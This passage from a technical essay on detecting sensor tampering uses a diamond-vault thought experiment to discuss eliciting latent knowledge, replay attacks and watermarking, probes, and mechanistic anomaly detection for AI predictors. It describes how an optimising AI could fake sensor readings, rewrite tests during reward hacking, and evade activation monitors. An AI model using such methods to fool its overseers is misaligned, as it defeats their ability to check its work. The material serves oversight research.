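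But an attacker who can also open a valve can steal as much water as they like by tracking how much the theft has lowered the level and adding that amount back to the reading. Pasqualetti and colleagues construct such an attack on a model of a city water network. For the vault, knowing the physics therefore helps most against someone who can fake the readings but can't change the room, whereas a plan that operates the vault's machinery can do both.

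### Sensors that the planner ignores

The owner could instead install sensors that play no part in choosing the plan. John Wentworth argues for this in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*. The predictor learns to forecast every sensor, but the search scores plans only on the ordinary ones. The owner then compares the forecasts for the ordinary sensors with those for the held-out ones. If the predictor forecasts a diamond on the ordinary cameras but an empty pedestal on the held-out camera, the forecasts indicate tampering, and the owner finds out before running the plan.

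The argument depends on the search rewarding plans only for fooling the ordinary cameras. Fooling the held-out camera as well doesn't raise a plan's score. If doing so uses any resources that would make the main fake more reliable, the search will select a plan that leaves the held-out camera alone.

The search may fool the extra camera by accident. A commenter on Wentworth's post observed that a screen placed far enough in front of two neighbouring cameras deceives both. Another added that the problem gets worse with more ordinary cameras, because the easiest way to fool a grid of them may be to put a counterfeit diamond on the pedestal. A held-out sensor is more useful if it measures something different, such as weight or sound, that a visual fake wouldn't reproduce correctly.

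Wentworth agrees with a commenter that the alarm is good for about one use, because adjusting the system until the alarm stops selects both for honest systems and for ones that fool the held-out sensors. Others in the discussion thought the sensors could stay useful for a few rounds, especially if the owner switched to a completely different design each time. They still expected each failure to make the next success less reassuring, because a failure shows that the training tends to produce systems that fake readings.

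None of this stops a human thief who wants to deceive the owner, because that thief has reason to fake the held-out sensors too. Wentworth suggests using earlier footage as the held-out data. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief doesn't know about, the fake will lack it. This check fails if the thief put up the screen before the first recording, or knows every detail of the diamond, perhaps from having a camera pointed at the real one.

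A stricter proposal keeps the extra sensors out of the predictor's training. The owner then gets no forecasts for them, but people can use their readings when labelling training cases as "diamond present" or "diamond gone" for a model that answers questions about the vault. These better-informed labels are meant to teach the model to report the truth. Christiano's counterexample is a model that learns to predict what a person who saw all the sensors would conclude. It could detect the extra sensors in the room, or infer where they are from the owner's past behaviour. Predicting all the sensors may then be hardly more complicated than predicting one, and a plan that fakes all their readings still gets the answer "diamond present". Christiano presents this as a possibility and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

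### A secret signal

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and played back recordings of normal readings to the plant's operators. Ahmed and colleagues (2022) note in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks* that replayed readings are statistically identical to true ones while a plant is in a steady state, and that an attacker can produce them without a model of the plant. Bruno Sinopoli, a control engineer, compared the method to intruders' use of old security videos in a talk for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*.

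Even a monitor that forecasts every reading can miss a replay. In a simple plant, the next reading might be *ay* + *bu* + *e*, where *y* is the present reading, *u* the controller's command and *e* random noise. During a replay, the controller receives an old reading and computes the same command as when that reading was recorded, so the monitor makes the same forecast. The next recorded reading differs from that forecast only by the old noise, so the forecast errors have exactly the same distribution as in normal operation.

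Sinopoli and Yilin Mo proposed physical watermarking in 2009 to break this agreement. Like the owner who switches the lamp at random, the controller adds a small secret random number *w* to each command and logs it. When the readings are real, the forecast accounts for *w* and the error is still *e*. In a replay, the recording reflects an old number *w*′, so the error becomes *e* + *b*(*w*′ − *w*). These errors are larger than normal and correlated with the logged numbers.

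A detector needs far fewer readings if it can use the log. If the watermark's effect on the readings has a tenth of the variance of the noise, a detector that checks only the size of the errors accumulates a KL divergence of about 0.009 per reading. One that also compares the errors with the log accumulates about 0.052. The shifted fake reached a total divergence of 8 after 10,000 readings. Reaching the same total here takes about 900 readings without the log and about 150 with it.

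A stronger watermark speeds up detection but disturbs the plant more. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, optimise this trade-off for a linear plant whose parameters the controller must learn as it runs. Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025), in *DynaMark*, instead train a policy that strengthens the watermark when an attack seems more likely. This policy detected replays on an emulated machine-tool controller after an average of about one time step. When they rewarded the policy only for detection, the delay fell to zero, but the watermark became about 130 times larger and disturbed the machine about 100 times as much. When they rewarded it only for saving energy, the average delay was 34 steps.

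They also ran their policy on a real stepper motor, and the policy's estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples after a replay began. In an emulation of the same motor, the method of Liu and colleagues converged to watermarks too weak to detect replays reliably. That method assumes the plant's behaviour stays fixed, but the motor's behaviour changes with its speed and direction.

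A test closer to the vault uses camera images. Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, simulated a robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. Partway through, the attacker replaces the camera's images with a recording. The detector compresses each image to 64 numbers and predicts how they should change in response to the watermarked commands. Without a watermark, it caught none of 30 replays. With one, it caught 29 after they began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. (In the remaining episode, it had already raised the alarm before the replay started.)

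With the watermark, the detector also raised the alarm in 6 of 30 episodes with no attack, compared with none without it. If only one episode in a hundred contained a replay, fewer than one alarm in twenty would be correct. Still, the watermark gave the detector useful evidence where it had none before, even though the recorded images were as genuine as before.

### When the fake responds to the signal

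Watermarking works against attackers who replay old data. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* shows that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme catches attackers who only eavesdrop but fails against those who also work out a model of the system. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* identifies a related weakness in early designs, which relied on the attacker not using live commands and readings to generate convincing new outputs. It proposes a more robust watermark for attackers who can see some of this live data.

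Pasqualetti and colleagues prove a more general limit for active monitors, which are dynamic monitors that also inject a signal of their own. Whether an undetectable attack exists doesn't depend on that signal, and the attacker doesn't need to know it. In a linear system, the readings are the response to the signal plus the response to the attack, so an attack that would go unnoticed without the signal still goes unnoticed when the signal is added. The thief at the water tank adds a correction to the live reading instead of replacing it, so the watermark comes through intact and the attack is harder to detect than a replay.

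This is consistent with Satchidanandan and Kumar's proof that a secret random signal, or watermark, prevents a malicious sensor from introducing any significant distortion without detection, because the two results assume different attackers. Satchidanandan and Kumar's attacker can only misreport the readings of a linear plant and doesn't know the random signal. Pasqualetti and colleagues let the attacker also act on the plant and know its full state at all times. An overseer considering a watermark should find out which of these attackers they face.

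One response is to stop the attacker from learning the system well enough to compute the correction. In the "moving target" defence that Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues discuss, the defender does this by continually changing how the system behaves. This works only if the defender can alter the system safely and the attacker can't learn the changes as they happen.

The theorem about active monitors doesn't quite cover the vault's randomly switched lamp, because a missing diamond adds no reflections to the image and the fake has to show the right glint whenever the lamp is on. But anyone in the room can see the lamp. A device in front of the lens can measure the light and draw a diamond lit in the same way, so the owner can detect the fake only by any delay or error in the drawing. If the owner scores plans on whether the forecast images agree with the lamp, the search will favour devices that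 draw quickly and accurately.

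## Finding what the model sees that the detector does not

If a fake responds correctly to every signal the owner can send, further analysis of the images will not expose it, so the owner has to look inside the predictor. But a neural network computes its activations, the numbers between its input and its output, from the input alone. By the data-processing inequality, the activations cannot separate honest cases from tampered ones any better than the input can, which makes it puzzling how they could ever reveal tampering.

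The model's input can differ from the detector's. The vault's predictor takes a plan as input, while an ordinary tamper detector takes images. To find out whether an internal signal could help, an engineer should list every input to the model's computation and check whether any of them differs between honest and tampered cases.

### A model that reads only the images

Suppose the owner trains a network to describe camera footage and attaches a detector to its activations. If the fake is perfect, the activations have the same distribution for real and faked footage, as any embedding of the images would, so the detector can do no better than chance.

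Khazraei and Pajic's theorem about strictly stealthy attacks on control systems already covers this case, because it holds even when the detector receives the controller's internal state along with the sensor readings. The controller computes each new state from the previous state and the latest reading, so if the readings have their usual distribution, the states do too. A controller that adds a secret watermark is different, because its state includes random numbers that never came through the sensors.

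Even the vault's predictor can end up limited to observations if someone uses it carelessly. Suppose the vault has carried out a plan, and an auditor runs the predictor on the resulting footage with "do nothing" as the next plan. The activations now depend only on the footage and a fixed plan, so a perfect fake passes. The auditor has to give the predictor the plan that the vault carried out.

### A predictor that reads the plan

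A predictor turns a starting situation and a plan into activations, then turns the activations into forecast images. Each step can lose information about tampering but can't add any. A perfect fake makes the forecast images the same with or without tampering, so a detector that reads only the images can't tell the two cases apart. The activations may still differ, and how well a detector can use them to separate the cases is limited by the total variation distance between honest and tampered inputs, which may be as high as 1.

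The Alignment Research Center proposes a small test bed of this kind. A robot moves around a grid containing rocks and a diamond, which sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. A model receives the starting layout and the robot's moves, and learns to predict the colour in front of each camera and the weight on the plate. The robot can trap the robber, or it can push diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and let something of the right weight end up on the plate. The readings may be the same either way, but the moves the model receives are different.

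This works only for tampering that the model's input helps predict. Suppose an outside thief tosses a coin each night to decide whether to steal the diamond and play perfect footage, and nothing in the starting situation helps predict the decision. The predictor's inputs then have the same distribution on both kinds of night. It correctly predicts a diamond on camera every time, and its activations contain no information about which nights the diamond is gone. So a detector that reads the predictor's activations is best suited to fakes produced by the vault's own plan, which are also the fakes the search selects for.

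### Information and computation

If the plan contains the evidence, a detector could in principle just read the plan. But the owner lacks the computation needed to work out what happens in the room from a long list of motor commands. The predictor has to do much of that computation anyway to forecast the images.

Suppose a plan sets two switches, each on half the time, and a fake screen goes up if exactly one of them is on. Someone has to look at both switches to tell whether the screen is up, because it goes up half the time whether either one is on or off. In a real plan, thousands of commands may interact like this, and their effects also depend on the layout of the room.

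Ordinary information theory ignores this difficulty because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the observer's limits into the definition. Let *V* be the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use, including rules that ignore the data. Let *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) be the lowest average surprisal that any rule in *V* can achieve when it forecasts *Y* from *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*) the lowest it can achieve without *X*. The usable information that *X* provides about *Y* is

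*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

In the example, let *Y* be whether the screen goes up, and let *V* contain only rules that turn a weighted sum of their inputs into a probability. With no data, the best forecast is 50%, which has an average surprisal of 1 bit. With both switches as inputs, the best rule still gives 50% every time, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Suppose the predictor contains a unit that outputs 1 when the switches differ. A rule that takes this unit as input forecasts the screen perfectly, so the usable information is 1 bit. With unlimited computation, the switches alone would also provide 1 bit.

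Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. With enough computation, anyone could recover the text, so the encrypted message and the text contain the same information in the ordinary sense. But the encrypted message is of little use to a reader who can't break the cipher. Because decryption increases usable information, they say it violates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) denies that such cases violate the inequality, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the inequality holds for ordinary information but not for usable information.

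But computation can only reveal information that is already in the data. Xu and colleagues prove that if *X* and *Y* are independent, the usable information is zero for every *V*. That is why processing doesn't help with perfectly faked images. A complicated plan can look just as uninformative to a simple detector, but it contains evidence that the right computation would reveal.

The same distinction makes some imperfect fakes as hard to catch as perfect ones. Suppose the noise in honest footage amounts to a million random bits, and a thief's device generates its noise from a 256-bit secret seed. The device can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, so the total variation distance is almost exactly 1. A detector that tried every seed would almost never be wrong, but no computer could try that many. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that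 the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks random to any observer who has realistic computing power and lacks the seed. (Cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it.) If the plan contains the seed, however, a detector that can find it there can check the footage immediately.

An engineer can estimate usable information by training simple detectors on labelled cases. Suppose half the cases are tampered, so guessing gives an average surprisal of 1 bit. If the best linear detector averages 0.95 bits on new cases when given the plan and 0.30 when given the activations, the plan provides about 0.05 usable bits and the activations about 0.70. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates converge at a known rate if *V*, the set of allowed detectors, is simple enough. The owner still needs labelled examples of tampering, which are scarce.

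A low score for the activations doesn't prove that they lack the evidence either. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a network may represent a quantity so nonlinearly that a simple reader gets little from it. It also defines a measure of the usable information that one source provides beyond another. This measure is better for the vault, because the owner already has the images and can understand some of the plans.

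### An agent that did the tampering

Sometimes the system is an agent that acts step by step, such as a language model that writes a program and runs the tests. If it rewrote the tests so that they always pass, it may have information about the tampering that the test results don't show. An article on *informed oversight* considers letting the overseer see an agent's thought processes as well as its action, so that the overseer can use all the information the agent has. The drawback is that the overseer then needs to understand something about how the agent's mind is organised.

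How much an agent's activations add depends on what the overseer already has. A language model computes its activations from its weights and the text so far, so an overseer with both can recompute them. The activations then contain no extra information, although they may make the evidence in the text easier to use, as the predictor's activations do for a plan. If the overseer's copy of the text omits some of the agent's commands or notes, the activations may reflect events that the overseer has no record of.

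Some apparent self-knowledge comes from the text. Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. After writing a sentence, a model can sometimes identify its own temperature, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses evidence that another model given the same prompt and sentence does just as well. The temperature affects only the choice of words, so the network can infer it only from the words chosen. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes such cases from its definition of introspection, which requires more than inference from the model's own outputs.

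The same reasoning applies to text that someone else inserts. *Latent Introspection* (2026) quotes an Anthropic abstract reporting that some models can use their memory of earlier intentions to tell their own outputs from inserted ones. A model keeps its earlier activations and draws on them later, and it can detect that inserted words don't fit what it was about to write. But if the words are exactly those the model would have chosen, the activations are the same too, and nothing inside the model marks the words as foreign.

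A model can register a change without reporting it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered models' answers while the models were still writing them. In all 19 models, surprisal rose after the change, yet almost none could say what had happened. Those that mentioned something odd blamed a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. An overseer who only asked the models would have missed the clear signal in their probabilities.

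Researchers disagree about how well models can report their own inner states. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access to those states mixed. Models trained to explain their own activations do so better than other models can, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this advantage to architecture, since another model must first learn to translate the activations into its own terms. The dispute matters less for a tamper detector, because the owner needs a reliable signal and can read it directly, whether or not the model can introspect.

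There is some evidence that such signals exist before or during misconduct. *Breaking Bad* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. Without using any examples of hacking, the researchers found a direction in models' activations that corresponds to things going badly. When they told models that a fix had failed the tests again, activity along this direction rose with the number of failures but not with the time the tests took. They also steered models along the direction and found that it drives hacking. The activations indicate how the model is responding to the failures, though they need not contain anything the transcript lacks, since an overseer could count the failures there too.

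Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained a monitor on labelled examples. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They gave both versions the same prompts and trained a classifier to tell them apart by their activations. They then tested the classifier on versions fine-tuned on a mix of both kinds of data. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of hacking it caught with the share of its alarms that were right, were between 0.76 and 0.95.

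That is a good result for versions that were new to the classifier, but weak evidence about hidden tampering. The labels used as ground truth came from GPT-4o, which judged the written answers. The scores therefore measure how well the monitor agrees with a reader of the output, and can't show that it would catch anything such a reader would miss.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Even when a predictor reads the plan and forecasts every image correctly, it may have no internal signal that separates honest cases from tampered ones. A network small enough to check by hand shows why, using an Alignment Research Center diagram in which the diamond appears safe if nobody tries to steal it, if a defence stops the thief, or if someone fakes the sensors.

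The input has three bits. *L* is 1 if the plan locks the vault, *T* is 1 if a thief comes, and *S* is 1 if the plan puts a fake screen in front of the camera. A condition in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

Network 1 first computes whether the diamond is there, and then what the camera shows:

*D* = [*L* + (1 − *T*) ≥ 1]

camera = [*D* + *S* ≥ 1]

Network 2 uses a single unit:

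camera = [*L* + (1 − *T*) + *S* ≥ 1]

| *L*, *T*, *S* | *D* in network 1 | Sum in network 2 | Camera in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0, 1, 1 (tampered)** | **0** | **1** | **1** |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **1, 1, 0 (honest)** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The honest plan (1, 1, 0) locks out a thief, while the tampered plan (0, 1, 1) lets the thief in and puts up the screen. Both networks predict a diamond on camera for both plans. In network 1, *D* is 1 for the honest plan and 0 for the tampered one, so a detector can raise the alarm whenever the camera shows a diamond but *D* is 0. This rule classifies all eight inputs correctly. In network 2, the only number between the input and the output is the sum, which is 1 for both plans. On these two plans, a detector that reads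 *D* has an AUROC of 1, and one that reads the sum has an AUROC of 0.5.

The two networks give the same forecast for every possible input, so testing their forecasts can't reveal which one the owner has. A predictor's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether there is an internal signal to find.

This qualifies the argument that the predictor must "know" about the tampering. In Christiano and colleagues' main test case, the predictor uses a network of variables, some as high-level as whether the diamond is in the room. It takes the past footage and the plan as given, computes the probabilities of everything else, and reads off the future footage. Any tampering it predicts has to show up somewhere in those probabilities. Network 1 is a tiny version of this, but network 2 has no variable for the diamond. Whether real predictors resemble network 1 is an empirical question.

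Here the owner could ignore both networks and read *S* from the input. This would work for the two plans in question, although it would also flag three inputs for which the screen goes up and the diamond is safe. A real plan contains motor commands, with no entry labelled "fake screen". *S* may depend on those commands as it did on the two switches, but in a far more complicated way, so someone would have to compute it from them first.

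A version of network 2 that received the raw switches would have to compare them to predict the image, because when the vault is unlocked and a thief comes, the camera shows a diamond only if the screen goes up. An earlier layer might then contain a usable signal about the screen, even though the network never represents the diamond.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found the same ambiguity in less contrived networks. They compared a network of four noisy units that feed back into one another with a simple one-way chain. At a fixed delay, the two have exactly the same distribution of outputs for every input, so no number of trials that record only inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Recording one interior unit as well distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, a KL divergence of about 0.18 per trial. Recording all four units reaches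 the same odds in about four trials.

He and colleagues also trained 30 networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of units that carries the answer, by copying activations from one input's run into another's and checking whether the output changed to match. For this to succeed more than 90% of the time, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. In a language model, the corresponding group grew from two components to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training. An engineer who finds a signal in one version of a predictor should therefore check for it again after further training.

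Sometimes retraining moves a signal without destroying it. In a two-layer linear network with output *W*₂*W*₁*x*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, leaves every output unchanged but changes the hidden layer's activations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) found weights that solve a task perfectly while the hidden layer's representations form the shape of an elephant. A detector built for the old hidden layer would give wrong readings on the new one, but another linear detector could recover exactly the same information.

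Other changes do remove information. Braun and colleagues show that the smallest weights that solve a task keep only the input information the task needs, while larger weights may keep much more. Robustness to noise in the weights forces a network to organise its hidden layer around the task, though accuracy on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. An engineer could therefore learn something about a predictor's internals by disturbing its weights slightly and measuring how much its forecasts worsen.

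## Choosing an internal signal

Even if the predictor computes something that differs between honest and tampered cases, the owner still has to find it among thousands of unlabelled activations and turn it into a suspicion score. Developers of language models also need to find useful signals in activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitoring activations directly more urgent.

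The simplest methods need only standard statistics. The most ambitious needs a mathematical definition of "explanation", which nobody has found yet.

### A probe for the diamond

A probe is a small model that reads a larger model's activations and estimates one latent variable, such as whether the diamond is there. If the activations are a list of numbers *h*, a linear probe computes the score *w* · *h* + *b*, a weighted sum plus a constant, and converts it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). An engineer collects cases where people are sure of the answer and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit those answers.

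Christiano and colleagues analyse a more powerful version, which they call a reporter. It can do much more computation on the activations and answers questions in ordinary language. They suggest getting reliable labels by having a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow every plan. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways that people would notice.

The probe could plausibly also be right about plans that people can't follow, because the predictor has already computed what happens in the room. But the labels fit two different interpretations.

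| Case | Is the diamond there? | Would a human watching say so? | Labelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible theft | No | No | Yes |
| Clumsy fake | No | No | Yes |
| Perfect fake | No | Yes | No |

A direct translator is a reporter that answers "is the diamond there?" by translating the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. A human simulator instead answers "would a human watching say the diamond is there?" It uses the plan and the forecast images to predict what a person would conclude. Both reporters fit every labelled case equally well and disagree only about the perfect fake, which is the case the owner needs help with.

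In the three-bit network with a unit *D* for the diamond, the labels don't determine how a probe weights *D* and the camera output *C*. *D* and *C* are equal for every input except the tampered one, where *D* is 0 and *C* is 1. Suppose a probe computes the score *w*₁*D* + *w*₂*C* − 2, and training on the other inputs stops when the weights add up to 4. On those inputs, the score is 2 when the diamond is there and −2 when it is gone, however the 4 is split between the weights.

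On the tampered plan, the score is *w*₂ − 2. The probe gives a 12% probability that the diamond is there if all the weight is on *D*, and 88% if all the weight is on *C*. Gradient descent starting from zero would raise both weights equally, because *D* and *C* never differ in training, and the probe would end up at 50%. If the network happened to store the camera output as 0 or 3 instead of 0 or 1, the same training would give 83%. The probe's output on the tampered plan would therefore depend on the scale the network happened to use.

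Labelling mistakes make this worse. If fakes fool the labellers in 10 of 1,000 cases, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 990. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally under all changes of circumstances simulates the evaluator.

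The impossibility theorem applies even if every label is correct, because a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems may produce the simulator. But the theorem doesn't rule out methods that do distinguish between them, such as ones that favour certain kinds of internal computation.

Researchers have proposed many such preferences. Christiano and colleagues consider favouring reporters that are simple, fast or dependent on early steps of the predictor's computation. The other two ideas in the table come from the Alignment Research Center's contest, which drew 197 proposals.

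| Favour reporters that | Why this might help | How a human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Are simple | Translating one concept may take less description than modelling a whole person | If the predictor thinks in atoms, translating "diamond" may be more complicated than modelling a person |
| Are fast | The predictor has already done the inference, so a translator can look up the answer | Simulating a person may be cheap compared with searching a huge predictor |
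| Read early steps | The predictor may work out the theft before it works out the final images | Once a thief controls the camera, what the human will believe is settled, even if the theft is not |
| Give varied answers | Only a translator distinguishes two worlds that have identical images | A simulator can use the predictor's state as a random seed and vary its answers arbitrarily |
| Change their answers gradually | Raising a screen slightly faster shouldn't turn "gone" into "there" | Small changes in activations can mean large changes in the world, like adding "not" to a sentence |

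These counterexamples describe possible predictors, and nobody has shown that real ones are like this. A linear probe is so simple that it can't simulate a person by itself. But it may still learn to report whether the screen shows a diamond instead of whether the diamond is there, because the first could be just as easy to read from the activations.

Better labels help more directly. Someone who designs a plan to fool the camera knows the diamond is gone, even if other people watching would not. In the three-bit network, adding the tampered plan with the label "gone" would move the probe's weight from *C* to *D*.

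Christiano and colleagues' counterexample to this strategy is a reporter that simulates a more careful person. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The designer exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates someone who checks all 100 will get every label right, but it will miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. Staged tampering can therefore rule out simulators of ordinary observers, but not of people as skilled as those who staged it.

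### Distance from normal activations

An owner with no convincing examples of tampering can look for unusual activations without deciding what they mean. This is similar to flagging improbable images, but it examines activations instead of images, so perfect tampering doesn't automatically defeat it.

The engineer runs the predictor on the trusted set and records the activations in each case. From these, the engineer calculates the mean *μ* and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new case with activations *x* is

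√[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)].

With a single activation, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also accounts for correlations. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across honest cases, with a correlation of 0.9. A case with activations (1.5, 1.5) has a distance of 1.5, which is unremarkable. A case with (1.5, −1.5) has a distance of 6.7, because two activations this strongly correlated almost never differ by so much. If the activations follow a bell curve, about 31% of honest cases are at least as far out as the first case, and fewer than one in a billion are as far out as the second.

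The method needs many trusted cases. With 4,000 activations, Σ has about 8 million distinct entries and can be inverted only if there are more than 4,000 trusted cases.

In a large network, ordinary variation in other activations can also hide the signal. Suppose 4,000 activations vary independently, each with standard deviation 1. The squared distance of an honest case from the honest mean averages 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. If tampering shifts one activation by 5 standard deviations, it adds only 25 to the average squared distance. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a detector using this distance catches about 9% of tampered cases. If the engineer knew which activation to check, a detector could catch nearly all of them.

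One solution is to summarise the activations first. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models trained to answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" does. The researchers put a probe on every layer, combined the probes' outputs into one short list, and calculated its Mahalanobis distance. They fitted the mean and covariance only to Alice's easy questions, then tested whether the distance could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The vault's owner would similarly have trusted examples only of plans simple enough to understand.

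An unusual activation can be unrelated to the reason for the output. In the original version of this test, a detector could succeed by noticing that the name wasn't "Alice". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones, and used different names for fitting and testing. On all but one of the datasets, Mahalanobis distance then did worse or no better than before.

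Another problem with their science questions was that more than 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". A score that depended only on the answer would flag almost every hard question, whoever was answering. Similarly, if all the vault's trusted plans are short, the distance may mostly measure a plan's length.

A more serious weakness is that a harmful computation may leave the activations looking normal. Keenan and colleagues point out that attackers have built inputs that trigger bad behaviour while imitating normal activation patterns. Johnston and colleagues also tried scores based on the activations' effects. They estimated how much the model's choice between "yes" and "no" would change if they replaced the activations of each attention head (a component that moves information between words) with their average, then looked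 for unusual patterns in these effects.

### The part that accounts for normal outputs

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, proposes taking this further. An engineer finds the part of the network that accounts for its outputs on the trusted set, then flags any input on which another part matters. The engineer doesn't have to understand what either part represents. The procedure has four steps:

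1. Collect plans that people wrote themselves and know to be free of tampering.
2. Find a part of the predictor that gives the right forecasts for these plans even when everything outside it is held at values from other trusted cases.
3. For a new plan, make one forecast with the whole predictor and another with only that part active.
4. Raise the alarm if the two forecasts differ by much more than they do on the trusted set.

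For example, suppose the trusted set for the two three-bit networks contains all four inputs without a fake screen (*S* = 0). Fixing *L* (the lock) or *T* (the thief) at either value would give a wrong forecast for at least one of these inputs. But fixing *S* at 0 changes none of the forecasts for these inputs, so the engineer can leave out the connection from *S*.

On the tampered plan (0, 1, 1), the whole network forecasts a diamond, but the part without *S* forecasts an empty pedestal, so the alarm goes off. On the honest plan (1, 1, 0), both forecast a diamond. The test is right for all eight inputs, including the three that a detector reading only *S* would wrongly flag. It also works for the network whose hidden sum was the same for both plans, because it checks which connections matter, not just the value they produce.

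A real predictor may have no such unused connection. It probably forecasts a fake screen using much of the same computation it uses for doors, motors and reflected light. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies a related gap in current methods for splitting a network into components. These methods find which features are active, but not the mechanisms in the network's parameters that produce them.

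Several explanations may also fit the trusted set. Suppose it contains no thieves, so the camera always shows a diamond. One partial network predicts a diamond because no thief comes. Another holds every input at its usual value, so it predicts a diamond whatever happens and would never expose a faked image.

In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner and colleagues suggest raising the alarm if any explanation works on the trusted set but fails on the new input. In this example, the explanation "because nobody comes" fails on the tampered plan, so the detector catches it. But that explanation also fails when a lock stops a thief, so the detector would flag an honest but unfamiliar success. Jenner and colleagues note that researchers have no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of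 the problem.

Keenan and colleagues test the network without dividing it into parts. They make many small random changes to all its weights and record how the loss changes on the trusted cases and on the new case. For the new case, the loss measures how far the altered network's answer is from the original network's answer. If the new case relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation is grounds for suspicion.

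The theory assumes that a hidden mechanism doesn't harm normal performance, so the mechanism should depend mostly on weight changes that make little difference to the trusted cases. This assumption fits a backdoor, a secret trigger that someone has trained into a model. It fits the vault less well, because a predictor may need the same knowledge of optics to forecast how a real diamond and a picture of one will look.

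### The normal reason

Paul Christiano's proposal, as described in the Alignment Research Center's account of mechanistic anomaly detection, starts from a regularity in the predictor's forecasts. On the trusted set, millions of predicted pixels form the image of a diamond, cameras at different angles show consistent views of it, and it appears to remain the same diamond over time. The proposal is to find the normal reason for this regularity, then check whether that reason also explains the diamond's appearance in a new case.

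Christiano wants to explain the regularity using only the predictor's weights and inputs, since these determine its forecasts regardless of how training produced it. This excludes the explanation that diamonds usually stay where they are and that training matched the predictor to reality. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might instead be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

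Suppose a thief replaces the diamond between two frames of video with a copy that matches it atom for atom. Neither the cameras nor any later examination of the stone would reveal the swap. But the normal reason for the diamond to look the same in both frames no longer applies. A diamond's atoms usually stay in place because the forces between them resist small disturbances. Here the thief caused an enormous disturbance, carefully designed to leave the same arrangement behind.

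Christiano suggests that if an action keeps the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could plausibly define it as not stealing the diamond. The owner could then define theft by how the diamond came to appear on camera, without listing every kind of fake.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the idea with a small program that takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It outputs 1 if *b* is at least as large as both of the others, which happens about a third of the time, or if *a* equals *c*, which is very rare. A short proof shows that the program outputs 1 whenever *b* is the largest. The program outputs 1 for both (5, 9, 2) and (7, 3, 7), but the proof covers only the first. A method that could use such a proof as an explanation could therefore identify that the program outputs 1 for a different reason on (7, 3, 7).

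### How much a reason may leave out

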